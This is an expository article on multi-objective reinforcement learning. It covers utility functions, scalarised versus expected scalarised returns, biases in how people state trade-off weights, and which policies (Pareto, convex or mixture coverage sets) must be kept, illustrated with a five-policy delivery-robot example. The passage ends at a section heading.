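# Eliciting a user's preferences over several objectives when the trade-off is unknown

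## The problem: several objectives and no stated trade-off

Multi-objective preference elicitation is the task of finding out how much of one goal a user would give up to get more of another, so that a machine can act on the answer. For example, the owner of a delivery robot wants parcels to arrive quickly and nobody to be hit, but driving faster makes a collision more likely. If the owner could say that one point of safety is worth exactly two points of speed, the engineers would have a fairly ordinary optimisation problem. Most owners can't be that exact, but the robot still has to choose how fast to drive.

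Most of the research on this comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that picks the actions) learns by trial and error from a reward signal. In the multi-objective kind, it receives several such signals. An agent that already has a model of its environment can instead compute what to do, which researchers call planning. The difference between planning and learning hardly matters for trade-offs.

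### From one reward to several

The usual model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (for the robot, where it is and who is standing in the corridor), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a probability distribution over starting states, and a reward function that assigns a number to every step. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$.

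A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. It may name one action per state or assign probabilities to several. Running the policy once produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return of that run. Returns usually differ from run to run because the environment is partly random; the average return is the policy's value. With a single reward signal, the value is a single number, so for a given start any two policies either tie or one of them is better. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) recall in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that, in this case, there is always a best policy that involves no randomness and depends only on the current state.

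A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs from this in one part only. Its reward function returns a vector $\mathbf{r}$ with one entry per objective, an objective being one quantity the user cares about, such as speed or safety. The value of a policy $\pi$ then becomes a vector too:

$$\mathbf{v}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots \;\big|\; \pi\,\big]$$

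Here $\mathbf{r}_1, \mathbf{r}_2, \dots$ are the reward vectors at successive steps, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over runs. This value vector lists the policy's expected total reward on each objective.

With a vector reward, policies can't always be ranked. One policy may be faster but less safe than another, and deciding which is better requires information about the user that the MOMDP doesn't contain.

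### The utility function

The extra information is a utility function $u$, which turns a vector of outcomes into one number measuring how good the vector is for the user. Much of the literature calls $u$ a scalarisation function. Researchers often assume only that $u$ is monotonically increasing, meaning that utility does not fall if an outcome gets better on some objectives and worse on none.

The simplest utility function is a weighted sum:

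$$u(\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

The weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ contains non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and each weight is the utility added by one unit of its objective. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 does not limit the preferences they can express. *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty* (Whiteson and Roijers, 2016) uses the example of collecting cans and bottles for money, where the revenue is the number of cans times the price per can plus the number of bottles times the price per bottle. Dividing both prices by their sum gives weights that sum to 1. It also divides every policy's revenue by the same number, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. With two objectives, a single weight therefore specifies the user's trade-off. Its meaning depends on the units, so a weight of 0.5 on speed means something different if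 speed is measured in metres per second than if it is measured in parcels per hour.

Linear utility has a large practical advantage when somebody knows the weights. A weighted sum can move inside an average and inside a sum over time steps (in the wording of *AETDICE* (2026), a framework for learning under non-linear utilities, linear utility commutes with the expectation), so that

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}\gamma^{k}\mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k}\gamma^{k}\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{k+1})\right]$$

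The designer can therefore take a weighted sum of the reward vector's entries at each step, use the result as the reward, and solve the problem with any standard algorithm for ordinary MDPs.

Real users may not have linear utility. Suppose a mine owner can choose between three policies with value vectors (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), where each entry is the yield of one mineral. With weight $w$ on the first mineral and $1-w$ on the second, the utilities are $3w$, $3(1-w)$ and 1. One of the first two is always at least 1.5, so (1, 1) is never optimal under a linear utility function. An owner might still prefer it because it keeps clients for both minerals at least partly satisfied. Roijers and colleagues conclude that such an owner has a non-linear utility function, whether or not the owner could write it down. Thresholds are another common source of non-linearity, since a user may need some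 minimum on one objective and get no utility below it.

### The average outcome or the single outcome

Once $u$ is non-linear, the designer has to decide when to apply it. Write $\mathbf{G}$ for the return vector of a single run. Scalarised expected returns (SER) takes the average over runs and then applies the utility function; expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies the utility function to each run and then takes the average:

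$$\text{SER:}\quad u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}\mid\pi]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ESR:}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\mid\pi\big]$$

SER suits a user who runs the same policy many times and cares about the overall result. The standard example is a daily commute. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a taxi ride costs 20 and takes 10, while a train ride costs 5 and takes 30. Suppose a commuter is content with a cost of at most 15 and a time of at most 20, and tosses a coin every morning to choose between them. The average cost is 12.5 and the average time is 20, so the policy gets the maximum score under SER. It scores zero under ESR because no single day meets both conditions, since the taxi is always too expensive and the train is always too slow.

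So SER fits the commute only if the commuter cares about average outcomes over many trips. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) make this depend on the employer. SER is right if the employer is flexible, because early days compensate for late ones, but a commuter whose employer fines every late arrival needs ESR, because each trip has to go well on its own.

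A one-off medical treatment is a less ambiguous case, because a patient goes through it once and never experiences the average. Roijers and colleagues discuss a system that learns drug regimes trading off symptom relief against side effects. Suppose a policy gives one patient maximum relief with heavy side effects, and the next patient little relief with few side effects. The average over patients may look excellent, although each patient would probably object to the result they got.

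The two criteria can favor different actions even in a tiny problem. In another example from the same survey, utility is the product of the two objectives. With a discount factor of 0.5, one action gives total returns of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, and a safe action always gives (1, 1), which has a utility of 1. Under SER the gamble is better, since its average return of (1.5, 1.5) has a utility of 2.25. Under ESR the gamble is worth 0 because every run scores zero on one objective, so the safe action is better.

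When utility is non-linear, a policy may also need to take past rewards into account. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes a two-step task in which utility is the smaller of the two objectives' total rewards. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and in the second step the agent chooses between the same two rewards. An agent that keeps track of its first reward can always choose the other one and end at (4, 4), for a utility of 4. If the policy depends only on the current state, the agent chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2 under ESR. The agent therefore has to track its accumulated rewards, which requires a reward signal (or a learned substitute) even after training. This may be an obstacle for a robot whose training rewards came from motion-capture cameras in a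 laboratory.

In 2013 Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on MOMDPs that used ESR, and much of the field has optimised SER since. The choice doesn't matter when utility is linear, because SER and ESR then agree. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) add a third criterion, which applies the utility function at every time step and adds up the results. It suits harms like a car's collisions, where ten light bumps don't amount to one violent crash. Mertens and colleagues also argue that a single problem can need all three criteria. For example, an employer whose staff handle toxic substances has to consider the dose in a day, the total over a month and the average over years. They support this argument with a constructed scheduling problem with three workers and three tasks, which shows that the gap between the criteria exists but gives little evidence of how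 often it matters.

### When the trade-off becomes known

The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton has proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward. If so, a designer should be able to turn any MOMDP into an ordinary MDP, and problems with several objectives might not need their own theory. Roijers and colleagues point out that someone doing this conversion has to specify the utility function and then build a single-reward MDP whose expected return equals that utility. They describe three situations in which either step fails or isn't worth the trouble.

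Sometimes the designer knows the weights from the start. If utility is linear, this is the easy case described above, and Whiteson and Roijers note that it is the only case in their classification that needs no multi-objective methods. If utility is non-linear, the building step is difficult because the utilities of individual time steps no longer add up to the utility of the whole sequence. Restoring additivity requires including the history of rewards in the state, which can greatly increase the number of states.

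The weights may also become known only when the agent goes into use. The survey's example is a public transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution low. Economists can put a price on lost working time, and the operator pays for pollution with credits bought on an open market, so both objectives convert into money. But the price of credits changes every day, and computing a new plan for a complex network that often may be infeasible. It can be better to compute a coverage set once, in advance. This is a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price. Each morning the operator looks up the price and picks the best policy for it.

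In the remaining situation, nobody ever states the weights. A new train line might make the same network more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and the planner may not know how much weight to give the view. If the planner is a committee, its members will also disagree about that weight. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a seriously ill patient weighing the chance of a cure against side effects, who would struggle to spell out every hypothetical trade-off in advance. The system can compute the sensible alternatives and help the user choose one. The utility function is then only implicit in the user's choice.

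The process has up to three phases: learning, selection and execution. If the designer knows the weights from the start, the agent learns one policy and executes it. Otherwise the agent learns a set of policies without knowing $\mathbf{w}$, a person or a program selects one, and the agent executes it. Learning works the same way whether the weights become known later, as in the transport example, or never, as in the patient's. Selection takes arithmetic in the first case and human judgement in the second.

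Hayes and colleagues later added three situations to the list. In the first, the agent asks the user about preferences while it is still learning, so selection and learning happen together. In the second, the user's preferences change over time. In the third, the user reviews the selected policy before it runs and may adjust the choice or add an objective that had been missed. They also describe two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly. The early study trained a controller on one hand-made reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions and parameter settings on the same task and found some better policies. One control task doesn't prove much in general, but it shows that a single guessed trade-off can give an acceptable result when better ones are possible.

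### A delivery robot with five policies

Suppose the delivery robot has five policies available, with scores for speed and safety where higher is better. Let $w$ be the weight on speed, so that safety gets $1-w$ and the utility of a policy is

$$u = w\cdot\text{speed} + (1-w)\cdot\text{safety}$$

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Utility at $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 7 |
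| C | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

The outcomes are deterministic, so each policy earns exactly its value vector in every run. SER and ESR therefore give the same utility for each of the five policies, whatever the utility function is, and can differ only if the robot switches between policies at random.

At equal weights, B scores highest, with $0.5\cdot 8 + 0.5\cdot 6 = 7$. A and D tie at 5.5, although A is the most reckless of the five and D the most cautious, so an owner who cares strongly about either objective would be unlikely to consider them equivalent. The 0.5 is only a placeholder, because the robot's owner has never stated a value for $w$.

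## Why users cannot simply state the trade-off

Engineers who build single-reward agents rarely ask anyone for a weight vector. They guess some weights, train the agent, watch what it does and change the weights if they dislike the result. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, an engineer working on a water reservoir starts with a large penalty for a flood, a reward for the power produced at each step and a penalty for each step in which farmers get too little water. Most practitioners seem to work this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

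Hayes and colleagues object to the routine on five grounds: the search is half blind, engineers make decisions the user should make, the agent's choices become hard to explain, a weighted sum can't express some preferences, and the agent needs retraining whenever preferences change. The evidence for these objections varies a lot.

### Tuning by hand

An engineer who stops at the first acceptable policy has tried only a few weightings, and a much better one may exist. The concrete case that Hayes and colleagues offer is the wet clutch mentioned earlier, a part that connects loads in heavy-duty transmissions. If its piston moves slowly, the clutch engages smoothly but takes a long time; if it moves fast, the clutch jerks. In an early report on the project, Gagliolo, Van Vaerenbergh and colleagues, in *Policy search reinforcement learning for automatic wet clutch engagement*, gave the agent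 a single reward at the moment of engagement, so that its return was

$$R = \gamma^{t}\,\frac{c}{v+c}$$

where $t$ is the time of engagement, $v$ is the piston's velocity at that moment and $c = 0.001$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a technical setting, but here it controls the trade-off. After preliminary tests with higher values, the team chose 0.5 as a good compromise. At that value, one extra unit of time halves the return, and so does raising the velocity from 0 to 0.001. The engineers had therefore fixed an exchange rate between speed and smoothness, in a form that few operators of the clutch would recognise as one.

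Van Vaerenbergh, Rodríguez and colleagues (*Improving wet clutch engagement with reinforcement learning*, 2012) then moved the learned control signal from simulation to a real clutch and improved it with a different reward, based on observed torque loss. Brys, Van Moffaert and colleagues (*On the Behaviour of Scalarization Methods for the Engagement of a Wet Clutch*, 2013) compared the trade-offs that several scalarisation methods could reach on the same task, using a simple search algorithm to explore the methods' parameters. Hayes and colleagues judge some of the later policies better but give no figures for the gain. Even a large gain would mostly support searching more systematically. Scalarisation still turns the objectives into one number before optimising, so the comparison is weak evidence against single rewards as such.

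Booth and colleagues provide better evidence that tuning by hand goes wrong. They gave 30 participants from four US research universities, most of them graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the food and water were in different corners. Participants chose four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Of the 30, 53% submitted a reward function whose optimal policy failed at the task for some placements of food and water. One of them gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, since that seemed better than being both. Rewards add up over time, so the best policy under these numbers was to stay at the water and drink forever. Everyone in the study knew what the agent should achieve, and there was only one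 objective, so the failures came entirely from turning a known goal into numbers.

Adjusting the numbers after watching the agent doesn't reliably fix this, because the agent's behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had tried, but not submitted, a reward function that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

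The objection that engineers make the user's decisions is harder to test, but one study comes close. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match a domain expert's preferences. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips and saw which clip in each pair the expert preferred. To check their weights, five participants had only the returns those weights gave to each clip. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final weights landed on the target pad in 20% of test runs. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of test runs.

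The standard errors are 20 and 18 percentage points, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But five people would produce a mean of 20% with a standard error of 20 points if one succeeded completely and four failed completely. This suggests that unaided tuning works for some people and fails for others, even when they can see the user's choices.

The complaint that a single value function makes decisions hard to explain seems weaker. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. With a single value function, an engineer can learn only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate estimates, the engineer might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely. The second explanation is more useful, but an engineer could train the robot on a weighted sum of the objectives and still keep a separate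 estimate for each one.

The mine owner's case showed that weighted sums mathematically can't express every preference. Hayes and colleagues concede that the loss may be minor in some domains, but they add that many people find it unacceptable to combine moral and economic concerns in a single formula. A robot's owner might understand what it means to express the harm of collisions in parcels per hour and still refuse to do it.

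Users' preferences can also change over time, though the papers reviewed here support this with an argument and examples, without measurements. A commuter may normally accept a slow, cheap journey but want a fast one on the day of an important meeting, so the usual weight is wrong that day. How disruptive such a change is depends on how much retraining the new weight requires. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which studies weights that vary over time, cites earlier evidence that continuing from a previously learned policy is much better than starting from scratch.

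### A weight is not an outcome

Even if the owner of the delivery robot can name a weight, they can't tell much from it about what the robot will do. With weight $w$ on speed, policy A has a utility of $1+9w$, B has $6+2w$ and D has $9-7w$. Policies C and E are never best. D is best when $w$ is below 1/3, B when $w$ is between 1/3 and 5/7, and A when $w$ is above 5/7.

| Weight on speed | Best policy | Speed | Safety |
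|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | D | 2 | 9 |
| between 1/3 and 5/7 | B | 8 | 6 |
| above 5/7 | A | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the engineer starts with a weight of 0.5 and the owner asks for a slightly safer robot. Lowering the weight to 0.4 changes nothing, and lowering it to 0.3 cuts speed from 8 to 2. The owner probably wanted C, which has a speed of 5 and a safety of 7, but no weight produces it. Raising the weight to 0.7 also changes nothing, and raising it to 0.8 cuts safety from 6 to 1.

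Trained agents show some of the same pattern. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024) reports an experiment in which an agent had to defend a network while keeping it accessible. The researchers changed the weights in steps of 0.1 and tested each resulting policy over 1,000 episodes. Weights on access between 0 and 0.2 gave similar performance. Above that, the two objectives traded off roughly linearly, until further increases greatly weakened defence for almost no extra access. So changing the weights can adjust the trade-off smoothly, but only over part of their range, and the engineer doesn't know in advance which part. In *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018), the agent was penalised for elapsed time and for accelerating forwards or backwards. Three of the six weight vectors put no weight on time, and all three led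 to an agent that did nothing.

The effect of a weight also depends on the units of its objective. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a simple problem with three actions and two objectives. Multiplying the first objective's rewards by 20, with the weights unchanged, made the learned policy favour the action that was best for that objective, even when the weights were meant to favour the other. The same can happen with the robot. If the engineer records speed in units a third as large, every speed score triples, and at equal weights A scores 15.5 against 15 for B. The reckless policy now scores highest, although the owner's opinion hasn't changed.

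The plateaus also help, because a rough estimate of the weight can be enough to choose a policy. If an owner can say only that the weight is between 0.4 and 0.7, B is the right choice because it is best throughout that range. The best policy changes only at weights of 1/3 and 5/7, but nobody knows these thresholds before computing the policies.

### What people do when asked for weights

For decades, decision analysts have asked people to assign weights to their objectives. Analysts usually call these objectives "attributes", and they often rescale each one so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. A weight then measures the value of going from worst to best, so it has to grow if that gap grows.

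Suppose an owner's weights are 0.4 on speed and 0.6 on safety in the original units. With all five policies available, speed runs from 2 to 10 and safety from 1 to 9. Both ranges are 8 points, so the weights on the rescaled objectives are also 0.4 and 0.6, and B is best. If a regulator bans A, speed runs from 2 to 8 and safety from 5 to 9. The correct rescaled weights are then equal, because their ratio is $0.4\cdot 6$ to $0.6\cdot 4$. But if the owner repeats 0.4 and 0.6, D scores 0.60 and B scores 0.55. The robot then chooses D and moves very slowly, although the owner still prefers B.

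People tend to adjust their weights less than the theory requires when the ranges of the attributes change. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and scored subjects' adjustments on an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is the full adjustment. The results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Beattie and Baron found in 1991 that weights were insensitive to the range in five of six experiments.

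Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt ran two experiments, and in the first, college students weighted the attributes of apartments and of sites for liquefied natural gas plants. They suggested, more charitably, that people have a plausible range in mind when they give a weight, and see no reason to change the weight after a superficial change in the options. If so, weights given for that range should be better than others, but von Nitzsch and Weber found that they weren't. Whichever explanation is correct, a program that takes the stated weight literally will pick the wrong policy.

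How an analyst divides the objectives can also affect the answer. Suppose the robot's engineer replaces "safety" with "no injuries" and "no damaged parcels". Together, the two should get the weight that safety had before. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) studied how such splits affect weights, and experiments of this type suggest that splitting an attribute increases its total weight.

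It is less clear how many individuals show this effect. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that researchers had drawn conclusions about individuals from the averages of large groups. Average weights tend towards equal shares. With equal shares, splitting safety into two objectives, so that there are three in total instead of two, would raise its weight from a half to two thirds. An average can therefore show the effect without describing any particular person.

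Anchoring may be one reason a person misstates their own weights. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), Jacobi and Hobbs conjecture that people start from equal weights and adjust too little, and they build a model to correct for this. For example, an owner whose real weight on speed is 0.8 might start at 0.5, move only halfway to 0.8, and say 0.65. The robot then runs B, although A would suit this owner better.

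These biases can exist only if the user has a real weight that the stated one misses. Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, gives a reason to doubt that. It holds that people work out a preference when asked for it, by asking themselves a series of questions, and that the earlier questions bring up more reasons than the later ones. The theory's main application is the gap between the price at which people will sell something they own and the lower price they would pay for it. Sellers think first of reasons to keep the object, and buyers of reasons to keep their money. When experimenters made people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap shrank or disappeared. If the same holds for the robot's owner, "how much speed would you give up for safety?" and "how much safety would you give up for speed?" could produce different weights. This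 is an extrapolation, since the experiments were about prices for goods.

### Unknown, unformed or absent

An owner who says "I don't know" when asked for a weight could be in quite different situations.

Some owners know the trade-off but can't express it. Such an owner always picks B over D and B over A, however the engineer words the question, but doesn't know that these choices put $w$ between 1/3 and 5/7. Better questions should solve this problem, because the owner's preference only needs to be translated into a value of $w$.

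Other owners haven't yet decided what trade-off they want. They may choose B after reading about late parcels and D after reading about a collision. Their answers may settle once they have seen the robot at work, but the elicitation will have helped create the preference it was meant to measure. Asking the same question in several ways is a partial check, because an owner with a settled view should give consistent answers.

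An owner may also have no trade-off at all, even after careful thought. The standard theory of utility excludes this with the completeness axiom, which requires that for any two options a person either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave utility theory its axioms, had doubts about this one themselves. They also recount an argument that Robert Aumann made in 1962: if a person can't choose between two options, forcing a decision violates that person's rationality. According to Drago and colleagues, Efe Ok showed in 2002 how to represent such preferences with several utility functions at once. The person prefers one option to another only if all of the functions agree. (Some complete preferences also escape any single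 utility function, such as a ranking in which the slightest gain in safety outweighs any amount of speed.)

Suppose the robot's owner finds both 0.3 and 0.5 reasonable as weights on speed and has no grounds for choosing between them. B scores higher than A at both weights, so the owner prefers B to A. But D scores higher than B at 0.3 (6.9 to 6.6) and lower at 0.5 (5.5 to 7), so the owner cannot rank B and D.

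This differs from indifference. If the engineer raises D's safety from 9 to 9.1, an indifferent owner should prefer D, but the owner who finds two weights reasonable still can't rank the pair, because B remains better at a weight of 0.5.

Users may say they cannot compare two options for different reasons, which are hard to tell apart in practice. Drago and colleagues distinguish answers caused by incomplete information, an ambiguous question or some irrationality on the user's part from those caused by a real conflict between the objectives. Methods that learn from human choices usually discard both kinds without distinguishing them. This loses useful information, since a pair that the user can't rank shows where the objectives conflict, but using such answers requires a statistical model that allows for them.

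Changing preferences are a separate problem. The commuter with the important meeting may have a definite trade-off every morning, but it may differ from one day to the next. Asking again solves that problem, but it doesn't help someone who has no trade-off to report.

### Asking for comparisons instead

Users don't need to state numbers, because the engineer can show them two policies and ask which is better. If the robot's owner has linear utility, choosing B over D means that $w$ is above 1/3, and choosing B over A means that it is below 5/7. These two easy answers are enough to establish that B is best, without the engineer asking about units, ranges or weights.

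Comparisons, though, help only if a program, not a person, turns them into weights. In Muslimani and colleagues' study, participants had 15 of the expert's comparisons to work from, and most participants without a score still seem to have failed. Comparisons also take effort, and the expert in that study reviewed 148 pairs of clips.

Comparisons don't remove every bias either. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested one method that asked directly for ratios between weights and another that calculated the weights by regression. The regression method was less biased, but its weights also adjusted too little to the range. If people construct preferences while answering, a choice between two policies may depend on which reasons come to mind first, just as a price does.

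A different problem arises when the owner has no ranking of B and D. If the engineer insists on an answer and the owner picks B, the program will conclude that $w$ is above 1/3 and rule out 0.3, a weight the owner still finds reasonable. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from the user's fundamental objectives, uses comparisons to set the weights, and presents getting definite weights instead of a probability distribution as an advantage. Definite weights are convenient for training, but they don't show whether the owner had a firm trade-off or was guessing.

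Finally, the owner can compare only what the engineer can show. Before the engineer can ask about B and D, somebody must have found both policies, or at least recorded behaviour that resembles them.

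## Which policies must be kept so that the choice can wait

An engineer who leaves the trade-off to the robot's owner still has to decide which policies to offer. Keeping all of them is rarely practical. A robot with three actions in each of 20 states has $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, policies that name one action per state. Most of these would suit nobody, so the engineer can discard them without knowing the owner's trade-off. How many the engineer can discard depends on what they assume about the owner.

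### The coverage set

Let $\Pi$ be the set of available policies, $\mathbf{v}^{\pi}$ the value vector of policy $\pi$, and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of utility functions the owner might have. If the owner cares about average outcomes (SER), the undominated set contains every policy that is best for at least one of these functions:

$$\text{Und}(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \exists\, u \in \mathcal{F}\ \ \forall \pi' \in \Pi,\ \ u(\mathbf{v}^{\pi}) \ge u(\mathbf{v}^{\pi'})\}$$

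A coverage set $C$ is a subset of the undominated set that still serves every possible owner:

$$\forall\, u \in \mathcal{F}\ \ \exists\, \pi \in C\ \ \forall \pi' \in \Pi:\ \ u(\mathbf{v}^{\pi}) \ge u(\mathbf{v}^{\pi'})$$

The undominated set and a coverage set can differ when policies tie. If two policies have the same value vector and are best for some owner, both belong to the undominated set, but a coverage set needs only one of them. Roijers and colleagues note that a problem can therefore have several coverage sets, and that finding the smallest may be harder than finding one that leaves out only some of the redundant policies.

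Because the definition starts from $\mathcal{F}$, the engineer has to say what they believe about the owner before discarding any policy. Without such a belief, the engineer has to keep every policy. Even E, with a speed of 4 and a safety of 5, would be the best choice for an owner who wanted a speed of exactly 4.

### If more is always better

Most engineers would at least assume that utility increases in both objectives. One value vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one:

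$$\mathbf{v} \succ_P \mathbf{v}' \iff v_i \ge v'_i \text{ for all } i \ \text{ and } \ v_i > v'_i \text{ for some } i$$

The Pareto front consists of all policies that no other policy dominates. A Pareto coverage set is a subset of the front that contains, for every available policy, one that dominates it or has the same value vector. In practice, this means keeping one policy for each distinct value vector on the front.

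The robot's policy B (8, 6) dominates E (4, 5), so we can discard E. Of the remaining four policies, each faster one is also less safe, so none dominates another. The Pareto coverage set is therefore A, B, C and D.

The engineer can't shrink this set further without assuming more, because each of the four policies is best for some increasing utility function. C, for example, is best for an owner who wants as much speed as possible but insists on a safety of at least 7. This owner's utility is the speed if safety reaches 7 and zero otherwise, so C scores 5, D scores 2, and the others score zero. Roijers and colleagues cite a general result for the Tchebycheff function, which scores a policy mainly by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With suitable settings, this function can make any policy on the front the best one.

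A large problem may have a huge Pareto front, with many policies whose values hardly differ. The engineer can shrink it by setting a tolerance $\epsilon$ and dropping a policy if adding $\epsilon$ to each of another policy's scores would make that other policy match or beat it on every objective. With a tolerance of 1, B covers C, because B's scores plus 1 are (9, 7). But the threshold owner would lose a lot if C were dropped. B misses the required safety by one point and is worth nothing to them, so they would have to fall back on D. A small tolerance guarantees a small loss only if utility changes gradually with the scores.

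Some engineers may be willing to assume that when two vectors have the same total over the objectives, the user prefers the one whose values are closer together. Such a user would prefer (5.5, 5.5) to A or D, and (6, 6) to C. B dominates both (5.5, 5.5) and (6, 6), so the engineer could keep only B. Roijers and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it makes sense only if a point of speed is comparable with a point of safety.

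### If utility is linear

When the utility function is linear, the policies to keep are those in a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every weight vector. In the previous section, the best policy in each weight range was D, B or A, so these three form a convex coverage set.

C is not optimal at any weight. Its utility is $7-2w$, which is at least as high as B's, $6+2w$, only when $w \le 1/4$, and at least as high as D's, $9-7w$, only when $w \ge 2/5$.

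Allowing the robot to randomise doesn't add to the policies it must keep, because every weight vector gives an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. At $w = 1/3$, B and D tie at 20/3, as does every policy that switches at random between them. Infinitely many policies are optimal for that weight, but the same three still include an optimal policy for every weight.

### If the robot may mix policies

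A mixture policy picks one of several base policies at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. Its value vector is the average of the base policies' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot uses B two thirds of the time and D one third, it gets

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,(8, 6) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(2, 9) = (6, 7)$$

The mixture is faster than C and just as safe, so it dominates C. An engineer who can offer mixtures no longer needs to keep C, even for owners with non-linear utility, as long as those owners care only about averages.

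Building on a result from 2009, Roijers and colleagues show that, in general, mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set form a Pareto coverage set. If some policy had a value vector that no mixture equalled or dominated, it would beat every policy in the convex coverage set for some weight vector. This is impossible because the set already contains a best policy for every weight vector.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that the attainable value vectors form a closed convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, and that deterministic policies reach all its corners. The engineer can reach points on the sides by mixing policies, but only policies from neighbouring corners. A and D are not neighbours, and using each half the time gives (6, 5), which is worse than B on both objectives.

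*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves the related result that every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weight vector if an agent may use stochastic policies. But knowing the weight may not be enough to find the policy. The mixture at (6, 7) is best only at $w = 1/3$, where it ties with B, D and every other mixture of the two. An agent that optimises for that weight could return any of them, and most would disappoint the threshold owner.

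Whether that owner should prefer the mixture to C depends on how they apply their threshold. Under SER the threshold applies to the mixture's average safety, which is 7, so the mixture is worth 6 and C only 5. Under ESR each run has to pass. Runs with B fail and score 0, and runs with D score 2, so the mixture averages about 0.67 while C still scores 5. The ESR utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its policies, so it can never exceed that of the best one. The engineer must therefore keep C for an owner who uses ESR.

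*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the SER side of this argument to support stochastic policies for welfare functions that favour balanced outcomes, since deterministic policies alone may miss the fairest average. But an average can be balanced even when every run is lopsided, as in the earlier gamble between (3, 0) and (0, 3), so a fair average may not suit users who need balance in every run.

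A mixture also needs many runs to reach the desired averages, according to Rădulescu and colleagues. Over three runs, the robot has a 30% chance of never using D, which would leave the average safety at 6. The engineer could remove this risk with a fixed rotation of B, B and D.

Rotation may also help where randomness is unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues mention clinical treatment, where choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate. They also give an example of rotation within a run, in which the three yields from the earlier mine example are available at every step and the discount factor is 0.9. Always taking (1, 1) gives a total of (10, 10), while alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives about (15.8, 14.2). A Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies may therefore need to include policies that change over time.

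| What the engineer assumes | Policies to keep |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B, C, D, E |
| Utility increases in both objectives, and every run uses the same policy | A, B, C, D |
| Utility increases in both objectives, only averages matter, and mixing is acceptable | A, B, D |
| Utility is linear | A, B, D |
| The owner prefers balance between the objectives | B |

Roijers and colleagues argue that, for users who care about averages, a Pareto coverage set is necessary only if utility could be non-linear and the agent is not allowed to randomise. In the other cases they consider where several policies must be kept, a convex coverage set is enough. Their argument contradicts the view, held by many researchers, that the Pareto front is the natural solution to any problem with several objectives.

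### When no policy is best

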